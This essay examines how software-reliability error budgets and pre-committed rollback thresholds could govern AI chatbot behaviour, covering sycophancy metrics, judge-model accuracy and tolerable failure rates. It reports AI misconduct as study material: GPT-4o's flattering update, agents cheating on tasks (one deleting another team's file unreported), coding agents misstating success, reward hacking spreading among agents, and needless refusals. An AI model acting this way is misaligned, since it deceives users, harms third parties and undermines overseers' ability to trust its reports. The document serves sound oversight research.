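# Error Budgets and Pre-Committed Rollback Thresholds for AI Model Behavior

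## How error budgets govern software releases

An error budget is the amount of failure that a team agrees in advance to tolerate from a service over a set period. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, which Google founded more than two decades ago to run its large online services and many other companies have since adopted. While failures stay within the budget, engineers keep releasing new versions. Once the budget is used up, engineers stop releasing and sometimes restore an earlier version. Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar decision whenever they change a model, but the failures that concern them include flattery, harmful advice and needless refusals as well as crashes and timeouts. Whether error budgets can work for those failures too depends largely on how they work in ordinary software.

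### Indicators, objectives and budgets

A service-level indicator is the number of good events divided by the total number of events. *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook for reliability engineers, gives examples such as the share of web requests that succeed or the share that finish within 100 milliseconds. A service-level objective is the level the indicator must meet over a stated period. The error budget is one minus the objective, so an objective of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%.

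After deciding what to count, a team must still choose how to measure it. Suppose the team cares about how fast its home page loads. The server's log misses requests that never reached the server. An automated probe catches those but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code running in each visitor's browser comes closest to measuring what people experience, but it needs extra infrastructure that can itself fail. Google treats all of these as versions of one indicator, each with its own errors and drawbacks.

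Google generally measures error budgets over a rolling window of four weeks. The window is rolling because people who suffer an outage on the last day of a month still remember it the next day, and it covers whole weeks so that it always contains the same number of weekends.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses a fictional mobile game whose engineers release new server code every day. The objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, so if the game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. When errors over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for top-priority bugs and security problems, until the service is back within its objective. The policy also has exemptions and provides for disputes to go to the chief technology officer. As the window rolls forward, bad days drop out of the count,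 so the service can recover partly by waiting.

A release freeze removes the largest source of outages, since Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of them to changes. The policy describes the freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment. It also has a smaller trigger. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a review of what went wrong and commit to at least one top-priority repair.

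An error budget also lets engineers compare different kinds of problems. In a worked example from Google, a service with a 97% objective has a budget of 109,897 errors over four weeks. A faulty release breaks it for four hours and causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget. A failed database server causes about 72,000, or 65%. But the server failure happens once in five years, while the company ships two or three bad releases every year. Over time the bad releases cause about twice as many errors, so the team should fix its release process first. The comparison works only because the budget counts errors from both causes equally.

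### Burn rates and alerts

To decide quickly whether something is wrong, reliability teams use the burn rate rather than a four-week total. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as how fast a service consumes its error budget relative to the objective. It equals the current error rate divided by the error rate the objective allows, so a constant burn rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period.

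An objective of 99.9% over 30 days allows an error rate of 0.1%, so an actual error rate of 1.44% gives a burn rate of 1.44 / 0.1 = 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so with steady traffic, one hour at a burn rate of 1 uses 1/720 of the budget. One hour at 14.4 uses 14.4/720, or 2%. At that rate, the whole budget is gone in 50 hours.

| Burn rate | Error rate (99.9% objective) | Time until the 30-day budget is gone |
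|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | 15 days |
| 10 | 1% | 3 days |
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43 minutes |

An alert that fires whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes exceeds 0.1% is too sensitive, because ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly budget. Google points out that a team could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore every one, and still meet its objective. Averaging over a longer window removes most of the false alarms, but the average stays high long after engineers have fixed the fault, so the alert keeps firing.

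Google recommends checking a long and a short window together. The alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. The one-hour window shows that the problem has used 2% of the budget, and the five-minute window shows that it is still happening. Once the errors stop, the alert ends within about five minutes, whereas an alert based on the one-hour window alone could continue for most of an hour. A second alert, which requires a burn rate above 6 over both the past six hours and the past 30 minutes, catches slower problems that have used 5% of the budget.

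Error budgets work poorly for services with little traffic. A service that receives ten requests an hour gets 7,200 in 30 days, so a 99.9% objective allows it seven failures. A single failed request uses 13.9% of the budget, and engineers cannot easily tell bad luck from a real fault. Google suggests generating artificial requests, pooling several small services or loosening the objective, but acknowledges that artificial requests can hide problems that only real users encounter. Rare but serious failures in AI systems pose much the same difficulty, even when traffic is heavy.

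### Canary releases and rollback

Reliability teams also try to limit how much of the budget any one release can use. In a canary release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users or traffic for a limited time and compare it with the old version, which serves everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version with a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. Releasing it to everyone produces an overall error rate of 20%, while releasing it to 5% of traffic reduces that to 1%. Against a 99.9% objective, those are burn rates of 200 and 10, so the canary release gives the team three days before the budget runs out instead of under four hours.

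The canary's error rate has to be compared with the old version's. Google notes that the canary's errors barely show on a graph of total traffic but are clear when the graph is split by version. If the two rates differ too much, as judged by a statistical test, the release system should pause and roll back, or call a human.

Rollback means returning users to an earlier version. Engineers can do this before they understand the fault. Without that option, they must find the defect, write a patch and release another version while users keep hitting errors. A freeze, by contrast, prevents further changes but leaves the current version running, even if it is faulty. A team that wants to undo a bad release therefore needs a rollback threshold, which is a level of some indicator, set before release, that requires a rollback or halt.

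### Why the target is never 100%

Error budgets allow for some failure, and Google gives several reasons for not making 100% reliability the objective. Even redundant components sometimes fail at the same time. Users also reach the service through phones and networks that fail more often than the service does. Google's *Embracing Risk* observes that someone with a 99% reliable smartphone cannot tell 99.99% service reliability from 99.999%, though an extra step of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. A team that reached 100% could stay there only by never changing anything. With an objective of 100%, every failure is a breach, so the team has no room to plan.

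Google sometimes uses up unspent error budget on purpose. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, describe Chubby, an internal Google system that failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not cope without it. Google's engineers now switch Chubby off for a while when it beats its objective for a quarter. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a team may spend its budget on anything as long as it does not overspend, and teams usually spend it on the risk of launching features sooner. This approach is much harder to accept when a failure is a reply that encourages someone to stop taking their medication than when it is a page that will not load.

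### One number for two teams

The budget was also meant to end a long-running dispute between product developers and reliability engineers. Companies judge developers on how fast they ship and reliability engineers on how seldom the service breaks, so developers push for releases and reliability engineers resist them. Each side also knows things the other does not. Google says that before budgets, teams usually reached an informal balance, but nobody could show that it reflected more than the participants' negotiating skill.

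The error budget was meant to replace haggling between developers and the reliability team with a shared number. Product managers set the objective, a monitoring system that belongs to neither side measures performance, and releases go ahead while budget remains. Google claims that this "removes the politics" from the negotiation and that developers start to police themselves, since a careless release may block a later launch. Before the arrangement can work, Google says, product managers must agree that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineering time, developers must agree to reduce risk once the budget is gone, and the reliability team must agree that it can maintain the objective without burning out.

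Google's account notes in parentheses that developers police themselves only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch. This condition deserves more prominence, because without that authority an error budget only tracks reliability and does not control releases.

Survey evidence covers adoption better than results. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey of 572 professionals, 46% used objectives. Of those users, 12% had set 100% as their strictest objective, despite advice against it, and 90% took some action after a miss. This suggests that most teams with objectives respond to them, but the survey does not show whether they took the action they had agreed on or whether their services became more reliable. The practice has lasted. *AI in SRE*, a recent Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still calls objectives and error budgets the industry standard.

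### How a chatbot changes

A company can change its chatbot's behavior by training the model further, rewriting its instructions, or altering the software around it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. In post-training, engineers take a base model that has already learned from a large body of data and first train it on examples of ideal replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one update, whereas reliability engineers prefer to release small, self-contained changes. The candidate then goes through tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests, and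 a comparison trial with a small number of real users, which is the step closest to a canary release.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, is much quicker to change. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the damage. The full rollback to the previous model began the next day and took around 24 hours.

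Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API that outside developers use. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to cut delays, introduced a bug on March 26 while trying to make stored data more efficient, and added a restriction to the prompt. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's internal tests missed all three problems, in part because they were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt change. Users noticed the reduced reasoning quickly, but Anthropic didn't reverse it until April 7, 34 days after making the change, which is longer than the entire window in Thurgood's example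 policy.

### Six premises

Desai (2020) warns in *When SLOs Attack* that service level objectives rest on an implicit model of how a service behaves, and that the model's simplifying assumptions do not always hold. They hold often enough for web servers. Governing an AI model's behavior in the same way requires at least six such assumptions.

1. Someone can recognize a failure. A web server labels its own failures with an error code, and monitoring software only has to count the codes. Even so, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, devote a chapter to major outages in which no single component fails. A flattering or dangerous reply is always of this sort, since the server delivers it successfully.

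2. A company can set a tolerable rate. For availability, the limit comes from what users notice and what they would pay for. It is less clear who could say how many harmful replies in a million are acceptable, or on what grounds.

3. Failures add up. The budget treats one error as equal to another, and Google already admits exceptions: if a contacts application shows one user's private contacts to another, the right response may be to take down the whole service, whatever the error count.

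4. A bad release shows itself quickly. Alerts with five-minute windows assume that harm appears within minutes of its cause and within a single request.

5. Reverting restores a good state. This is growing harder in ordinary software, where, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain, dozens of later changes may sit on top of the faulty one, and a rollback can remove security fixes along with the fault. With a chatbot there are also the users, who may have grown attached to the new version or already acted on its advice.

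6. Someone will act on the threshold. That person needs the authority to stop a release, and has to be willing to use it when the new version is popular.

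## What counts as a behavioral failure

A behavioral failure is a reply or conversation that works technically but breaks a stated rule about how the model should behave. No error code marks these failures, so a company that wants to count them has to write the rule and then have a person or another AI model judge which replies break it. Some replies are much easier to judge than others.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot explains. Nearly all graders would reach the same verdict from the exchange alone. Now suppose a user shares a sound business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant before correctly explaining why it should work. The reply's factual statements are all true, so the verdict depends on whether the rule covers tone. The verdict is harder to reach when a user plans to skip dinner for a month to lose weight, asks whether that is sensible, and the chatbot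 agrees. Agreeing may do no harm to most adults, but it could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, and the grader cannot tell from the text who is asking.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared graders that knew a user's circumstances with graders that did not. The graders without that knowledge rated replies as safer, and the gap was widest for the most vulnerable users. Adding details to the prompt that users might realistically disclose helped slightly for vulnerable users but did not close the gap. A company that grades replies on their text alone will therefore undercount failures, especially among the most vulnerable users.

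### How researchers measure sycophancy

Researchers have worked harder on measuring sycophancy than on measuring most other behavioral failures, but they still count it in several incompatible ways. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of a model's training, uses three existing benchmarks because no single one covers the whole behavior.

One of them deals with facts. Researchers ask a question, let the model answer, and then push back. "Regressive" sycophancy is the rate at which the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one, and "progressive" sycophancy is the rate at which it does the reverse, which is usually what the user would want. A test that counted every changed answer would mix the two. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when asked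 neutrally, which excludes errors the model makes out of ignorance. It also treats praise of the user as a separate behavior, so the reply about the brilliant business plan contains sycophantic praise but no sycophantic agreement.

A looser approach counts any agreement with the user's opinion as a failure. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) does this with 4,950 prompts on 33 topics, in which a user states a view and asks the model to agree. Software that looks for keywords and patterns gives each reply one point for agreeing, half a point for partly agreeing and none for disagreeing. Agreeing with a well-founded opinion earns the same score as agreeing with an unfounded one.

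Other tests concern the user's conduct or feelings, where there is often no correct answer. The best known is ELEPHANT, which covers 10,404 queries and 11 models, according to *PARROT* (2025). It measures how much a model protects the user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep up. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, GPT-4o grades each open-ended reply on three yes-or-no questions: whether it validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, and accepts the user's premise. On the first question, a reply that comforts a bereaved user could score the same as one that comforts a user who has just been cruel to a friend. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT's designers derived its dimensions from theory without checking whether people perceive them as distinct. Its own scale, validated with human raters, separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and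 excitement.

| Measure | What counts as sycophantic | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Regressive sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer under pressure | The correct answer |
| Opinion agreement | Agreeing with the user's stated view | None |
| ELEPHANT's open-ended questions | Validating, hedging or accepting the user's premise | A grader's rubric |
| Reddit conflicts | Siding with a poster whom most commenters blamed | The commenters' verdict |

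The last row comes from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. According to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), they gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones. People endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 88% of the time on average, a difference of 49 percentage points. (English-language reports gave the difference as "49% more often", which would put the models at about 58%. Lee argues for percentage points because the most agreeable model reached 94%, 55 points above the human average.) Many of those users may have behaved well, so 88% is not a failure rate. The researchers came closer to one with about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had blamed the poster. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them, though the standard here is still the majority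 opinion of Reddit commenters.

Whether sycophancy appears to be getting worse also depends on how it is measured. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged, but the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger. Two weeks later, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly gave up established climate facts when users pushed back. Both results can be true, because Queen and Zou fitted a trend across many models and note that an expired effect may remain strong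 in some of them. Still, a company that wanted to show progress on sycophancy could count how often its models abandon correct answers instead of how often they praise what the user prefers.

It is also unclear how much harm a sycophantic reply does. In the *Science* study's experiments, which had 2,405 participants, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The model measurably flattered participants and favored arguments for whatever they already leaned towards, but its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average, because the information outweighed the flattery.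 Making the model more sycophantic reduced this benefit, so the two studies agree on the direction of the effect. They differ on whether a typical sycophantic reply leaves the user worse off than no reply, which anyone setting a budget for harm would need to know.

Most of these tests also begin with a blank conversation, whereas many real users have long histories with a chatbot. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of interactions from each of 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user raised overly affirmative replies by 45%. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under sustained pressure over multiple turns.

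### What a judge model gets wrong

A chatbot with millions of users produces far more replies than people can read, so companies and researchers usually have a judge model grade them. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* paired 275 personas with its prompts, which made 1,361,250 combinations for each model, and describes human grading on that scale as prohibitively expensive.

A judge can err by passing a bad reply or by flagging an acceptable one. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true failure rate and the rate that the judge reports:

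flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and 0.2% of replies are actually failures, the judge will flag 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998, or about 1.18%, of replies. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 replies, both at this true failure rate and at double the rate.

| Per 100,000 replies | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.4% |
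|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 400 |
| Real failures flagged | 180 | 360 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 998 | 996 |
| Flagged rate | 1.18% | 1.36% |
| Share of flags that are false | 85% | 73% |

False alarms far outnumber real failures because acceptable replies are so much more common. If the objective allowed a failure rate of 0.2%, a team that counted every flag as a failure would calculate a burn rate of nearly 6 for a model that was exactly on budget. If a new version doubled the true failure rate, flags would rise by only about 15%, which could easily look like an ordinary fluctuation.

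A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, which gives the correct 0.2%. But the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes about the judge's accuracy. Suppose the team believes the specificity is 99%. If it is really 98.9%, the formula gives 0.31%, about one and a half times the true rate. If it is really 99.2%, the formula gives a failure rate below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than chance.

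Real judges can be far worse than the one in this example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and found that its sensitivity was about 20%. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be around 50%. The paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured how many kinds of defect the judge caught, while the formula needs the share of individual defects. The paper makes a firmer claim about a judge that flags nothing. That judge has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so the formula's denominator is zero and the true rate can't be calculated. A reported failure rate of 0% is then compatible with any true rate, and only human grading can narrow it down.

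The errors may also favor particular models. Queen and Zou found that judges' preference for their own output has strengthened since researchers first described it. A company that uses one of its models to grade another should probably check for this before trusting a comparison between versions. Judges can also change over time, which makes this week's rate hard to compare with last month's.

### Test sets and ordinary use

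Even a perfect judge can only report on the replies that it receives. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company calls production benchmarks, in which judge models check whether replies break its policies. It compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025 with an update from October 3, on which OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Restated as failure rates, some of the results were:

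| Category | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm (intent) | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |

Despite the name, OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." To estimate production failure rates from them, a company would need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled the mental health test, a failure rate of 7.4% would add about 7 failures per million conversations.

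Hard tests are still useful for comparing two versions because both answer the same questions, but the comparison can exaggerate progress. When a company picks cases because its current models fail them, some of those failures are due to chance, so a new model would do somewhat better on them even if it were no safer overall. On the mental health test, failures fell by 90%, while OpenAI summarized the update as reducing undesirable responses in this area by 65–80%.

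OpenAI wrote the mental health and emotional reliance tests after it had launched the August model, and then ran them on that model. No threshold on either test could therefore have stopped the August release. Unlike a web server's error codes, which cover faults that nobody predicted, a behavioral budget covers only the failures that someone has already thought to define.

Another kind of failure is cheating to complete an ordinary task. A test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs.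 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Differences as large as these are informative, but the scores would make a poor error budget. Each score is the unweighted mean of 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. In actual use, the first agent might cheat constantly or never, depending on how often its users set that sort of task. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so a rollback threshold of 5% would fall inside it. Gray Swan has two advantages over a company testing its own models. It keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells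 private evaluations to AI developers.

Failure rates differ again in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. This figure is closer to what an error budget needs because it is a share of work that people actually wanted done.

The choice of denominator can affect a measured failure rate as much as the choice of model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates of cheating on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's team tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three different prompts, audited all 1,518 runs individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt. The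 estimates differ partly because NIST divided by all runs, while the other two studies divided only by successful ones. The studies also covered different models and searched for cheating in different ways. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute rates.

An agent's surroundings can also change its failure rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company could therefore see its failure rate jump after a customer connected more agents, even though nobody had changed the model, and rolling back the model might do little to lower the rate.

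### What better measurement costs

The simplest remedy is to have people grade a random sample of real replies. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 7,700 replies, assuming the graders are always right. A large company can afford this, though it is slow if it must be done before every release. It also means that employees or contractors read users' conversations.

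At such a low failure rate, using human labels to correct a judge does not save money unless the company can reuse the labels. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, and reaching the same precision with the Rogan–Gladen formula would take human labels on about 48,000 acceptable replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the labels can carry over to another model if the judge makes the same errors at the same rates on both. On these figures, the company would have to reuse them for about seven releases to save money, and any new model with a noticeably different style could invalidate them. The paper also considers PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labeled sample and adjusts it if the judge flags a different share of replies in a larger, unlabeled sample. With the judge in the example above, this would save at most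 about 14% of the human labels, because so few of the judge's flags are correct.

Whichever method a company uses, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate, and proposes a way to choose which replies people label so that the interval is narrower. A company that sets a rollback threshold needs to decide in advance whether it will roll back when the corrected rate crosses the threshold or only when the whole interval does.

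Having people check only what the judge flags takes less work, and NIST did this with each case of cheating that it reported. In the example, they would read 1,178 of 100,000 replies and confirm 180 failures. If the true rate doubled, they would confirm 360, so the change would be obvious. The team would not know whether the judge had missed 20 failures or 2,000. But a company could set its objective for confirmed failures, as long as the judge catches about the same share of failures in the old version and the new one. Confirmed failures seem the most practical indicator for a budget, because the company can use them to compare versions without knowing the true rate.

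Companies can also narrow the definition to something graders can apply consistently, such as "the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason" instead of "the model was too flattering." A narrower definition covers fewer cases. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* requires a known correct answer, which excludes most personal advice, including the kinds of conflict in which the *Science* study found people less willing to apologize. *SyPS* (2026) covers more cases by defining the label separately for each dataset: agreement with a loaded statement in one, moral approval of the user in another, and a judge's verdict on open-ended questions. A combined rate would then be hard to interpret.

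*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a dataset called SycoDrift, whose labels record how valid each user's claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. The labels help a grader distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. This approach takes more work because someone has to label every claim, but it handles the flattering reply and much of the personal advice. It does not settle the case of the user who plans to skip dinner, because that user's claim may be valid for other people. A grader could judge that reply correctly only if the company knew about the user's eating disorder and told the grader.

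## How much failure to allow

Once a company can count behavioral failures, someone has to decide how many to accept. Many people would say that the only acceptable number of replies that encourage self-harm is zero.

### The case against zero

O'Reilly's account of Google's rule against aiming for 100% names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. No current AI model could meet a 100% target, even for a use such as answering medical questions, where one might be justified. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that 26 leading models hallucinated, or presented false information as fact, at rates between 22% and 94%. Those rates depend heavily on the test, but even the most honest agent in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs. Much lower rates still produce failures at scale. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling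 in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible rate of unsafe output from a well-trained model. At that rate, a service that sent a billion replies a day would send a thousand unsafe ones a day.

A company with a target of zero failures must either stop releasing models or ignore the target. Stopping releases does not prevent failures, because the old version keeps running. A zero target would have blocked OpenAI's October 2025 update because it still failed part of its mental health test, and users would have been left with a version that failed about ten times as often. A company could get closer to zero by having the model refuse every sensitive question, but then people who needed an answer would not get one.

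More likely, the company would keep the target and ignore it. Some teams in McCoy and Forsgren's survey had set objectives of 100%, and presumably their services still went down occasionally. A company without a realistic limit still has a failure rate but never has to defend it. Once it publishes a limit, doctors, regulators and users can argue that the limit is too high. Bajaj (2026) observes in *Evaluation Blindness* that teams rarely discuss what failure rate is acceptable for a particular use, and argue about benchmark scores instead.

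### Permission and consent

An error budget can look like permission to harm people up to a limit, and in ordinary reliability work it nearly is, since teams may use whatever budget is left. Defenders of a behavioral budget can reply that the number only sets the point at which releases must stop, and that engineers should still fix every failure they find below it. This reply works if the company gives up part of the original practice. It can keep releasing new versions while budget remains, but it should not accept a worse version just because the budget allows it.

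The people harmed also never agreed to the allowed failure rate. Someone who suffers an outage usually benefits from the launches that caused it. With a chatbot, most users may enjoy a warmer model while it worsens the delusions of a few. Some of the people affected don't use the chatbot, such as the other person in a quarrel where it takes the user's side. Keeping the old version also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, which is a reason to release new models in general but doesn't justify any particular failure rate.

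A better answer is to limit how unevenly failures are spread across users. If 99% of users have a failure rate of 0.05% and the other 1% have a rate of 5%, the average is still only about 0.1%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) suggests guaranteeing a minimum level of accuracy for each subgroup of patients. A chatbot company could set objectives for groups of users in the same way, to the extent that it knows who belongs to them. This makes the risk fairer but doesn't replace consent.

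### Grave and trivial failures

An ordinary error budget counts all failures equally, but no number of needless refusals is as bad as one reply that helps someone take their own life. A company can give severe failures more weight, budget for them separately, or act on the first confirmed case.

Bajaj uses weights. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget depends on how the company uses the model:

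| Use | Points allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
| Customer service | 5 |
| Internal work, such as document search | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

A system is "healthy" when it has used less than 50% of its error budget and "breached" when it has used more than 100%, with two levels in between. Bajaj says the classes follow regulated practice but does not derive the numbers from it.

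The weights are far too small. In Bajaj's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month, which gives it a budget of 100 points. It has one critical failure and one high-severity failure, for a total of 5 points. This is listed in Bajaj's table as 50% of the budget, which calls for a warning, but by the paper's formula it is 5%, which counts as healthy. The assistant could have 33 critical failures in a month and stay within budget. A critical failure would need a weight of 100 to use up the whole budget by itself.

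Larger weights would fix the example, but any system of weights lets a company trade one kind of failure for another. Under Bajaj's weights, eliminating six low-severity failures allows one more critical failure. A separate budget for each kind of failure prevents this. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, already grades each hazard category separately and also gives an overall grade. But separate budgets cause more false alarms. If a company has ten independent budgets and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is a 40% chance of at least one.

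For the gravest failures, a company can act on a single confirmed case. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes this for AI agents that businesses use. Song sorts every run into one of five classes:

- a prohibited action, such as leaking personal data
- an incorrect conclusion
- an avoidable abstention, in which the agent refuses or passes the case to a human although it had the evidence and authority to act
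- an appropriate abstention
- a correct resolution

The limit for prohibited actions is zero. Avoidable abstentions count against an error budget, so an agent cannot pass by handing everything to a human. Before a release, the agent attempts each test case three to five times, and it must pass every attempt on cases that test safety rules.

Song illustrates this with invented numbers for an agent that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises the share of cases passed from 91% to 93.5%, mostly by reducing needless abstentions, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of 20 relevant cases. The overall score favors release, but the limit of zero such failures blocks it.

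An agent that sometimes fails can still pass a test that allows zero failures. Suppose an agent leaks personal data in 1% of attempts. If it attempts 20 cases five times each, and the attempts are independent, it has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of leaking nothing.

After release, the company also has to decide how to respond to a single dangerous reply. If it rolled back a widely used chatbot after every one, no version would stay in use for long. A more workable rule is to investigate each confirmed case immediately, including whether the previous version fails in the same way. If it does, a rollback will not help, and the company needs to restrict the feature or fix the fault.

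### What to do as the budget runs out

An ordinary error budget leads to a release freeze, but an agent that makes mistakes can also lose some of its independence. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the usual formula to agents' decisions:

budget = (1 − objective) × number of decisions

While plenty of the budget remains, the company may let its agents do more without approval. As the budget shrinks, humans review more of the agents' decisions, and once it is gone, the agents get no new powers. Telukunta and colleagues model autonomy as a function of the remaining budget that never decreases as the budget grows. They do not specify the function further, so each company would have to decide after how many failures an agent loses each power.

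This response is more flexible than a freeze and can limit harm while engineers look for the cause. But the budget counts invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns together, so it still treats unlike failures as equal. It may also discourage honest reporting, because a team that records fewer failures keeps more autonomy for its agents.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) starts from British financial regulation, which already requires banks and other firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. This is the most disruption they can accept, usually expressed as the length of an outage. Shelby points out that a credit model can answer every request on time while its decisions slowly get worse, perhaps because the bank has started serving a different kind of customer. No outage occurs, so the bank never breaches its tolerance.

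Shelby wants firms to set a tolerance for wrong answers too, and to define in advance "how bad is too bad." When the model crosses that line, the firm switches to a fallback, such as a staffed call center. The tolerance applies to the service rather than the model, so a firm with a good fallback could switch sooner and lose less by doing so. Shelby gives no numbers, so each firm has to choose its own threshold, which is the hardest part of the decision.

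| Proposal | Limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | 1 to 100 weighted failures per 1,000 requests | Checked the categories of failure against 50 incidents, but not the budgets |
| Telukunta and colleagues | (1 − objective) × decisions, with autonomy tied to what remains | Draw on experience of running agents, but report no budget data |
| Song | No prohibited actions, and a budget for avoidable abstentions | Tested a small program with no AI model in it; the review example is invented |
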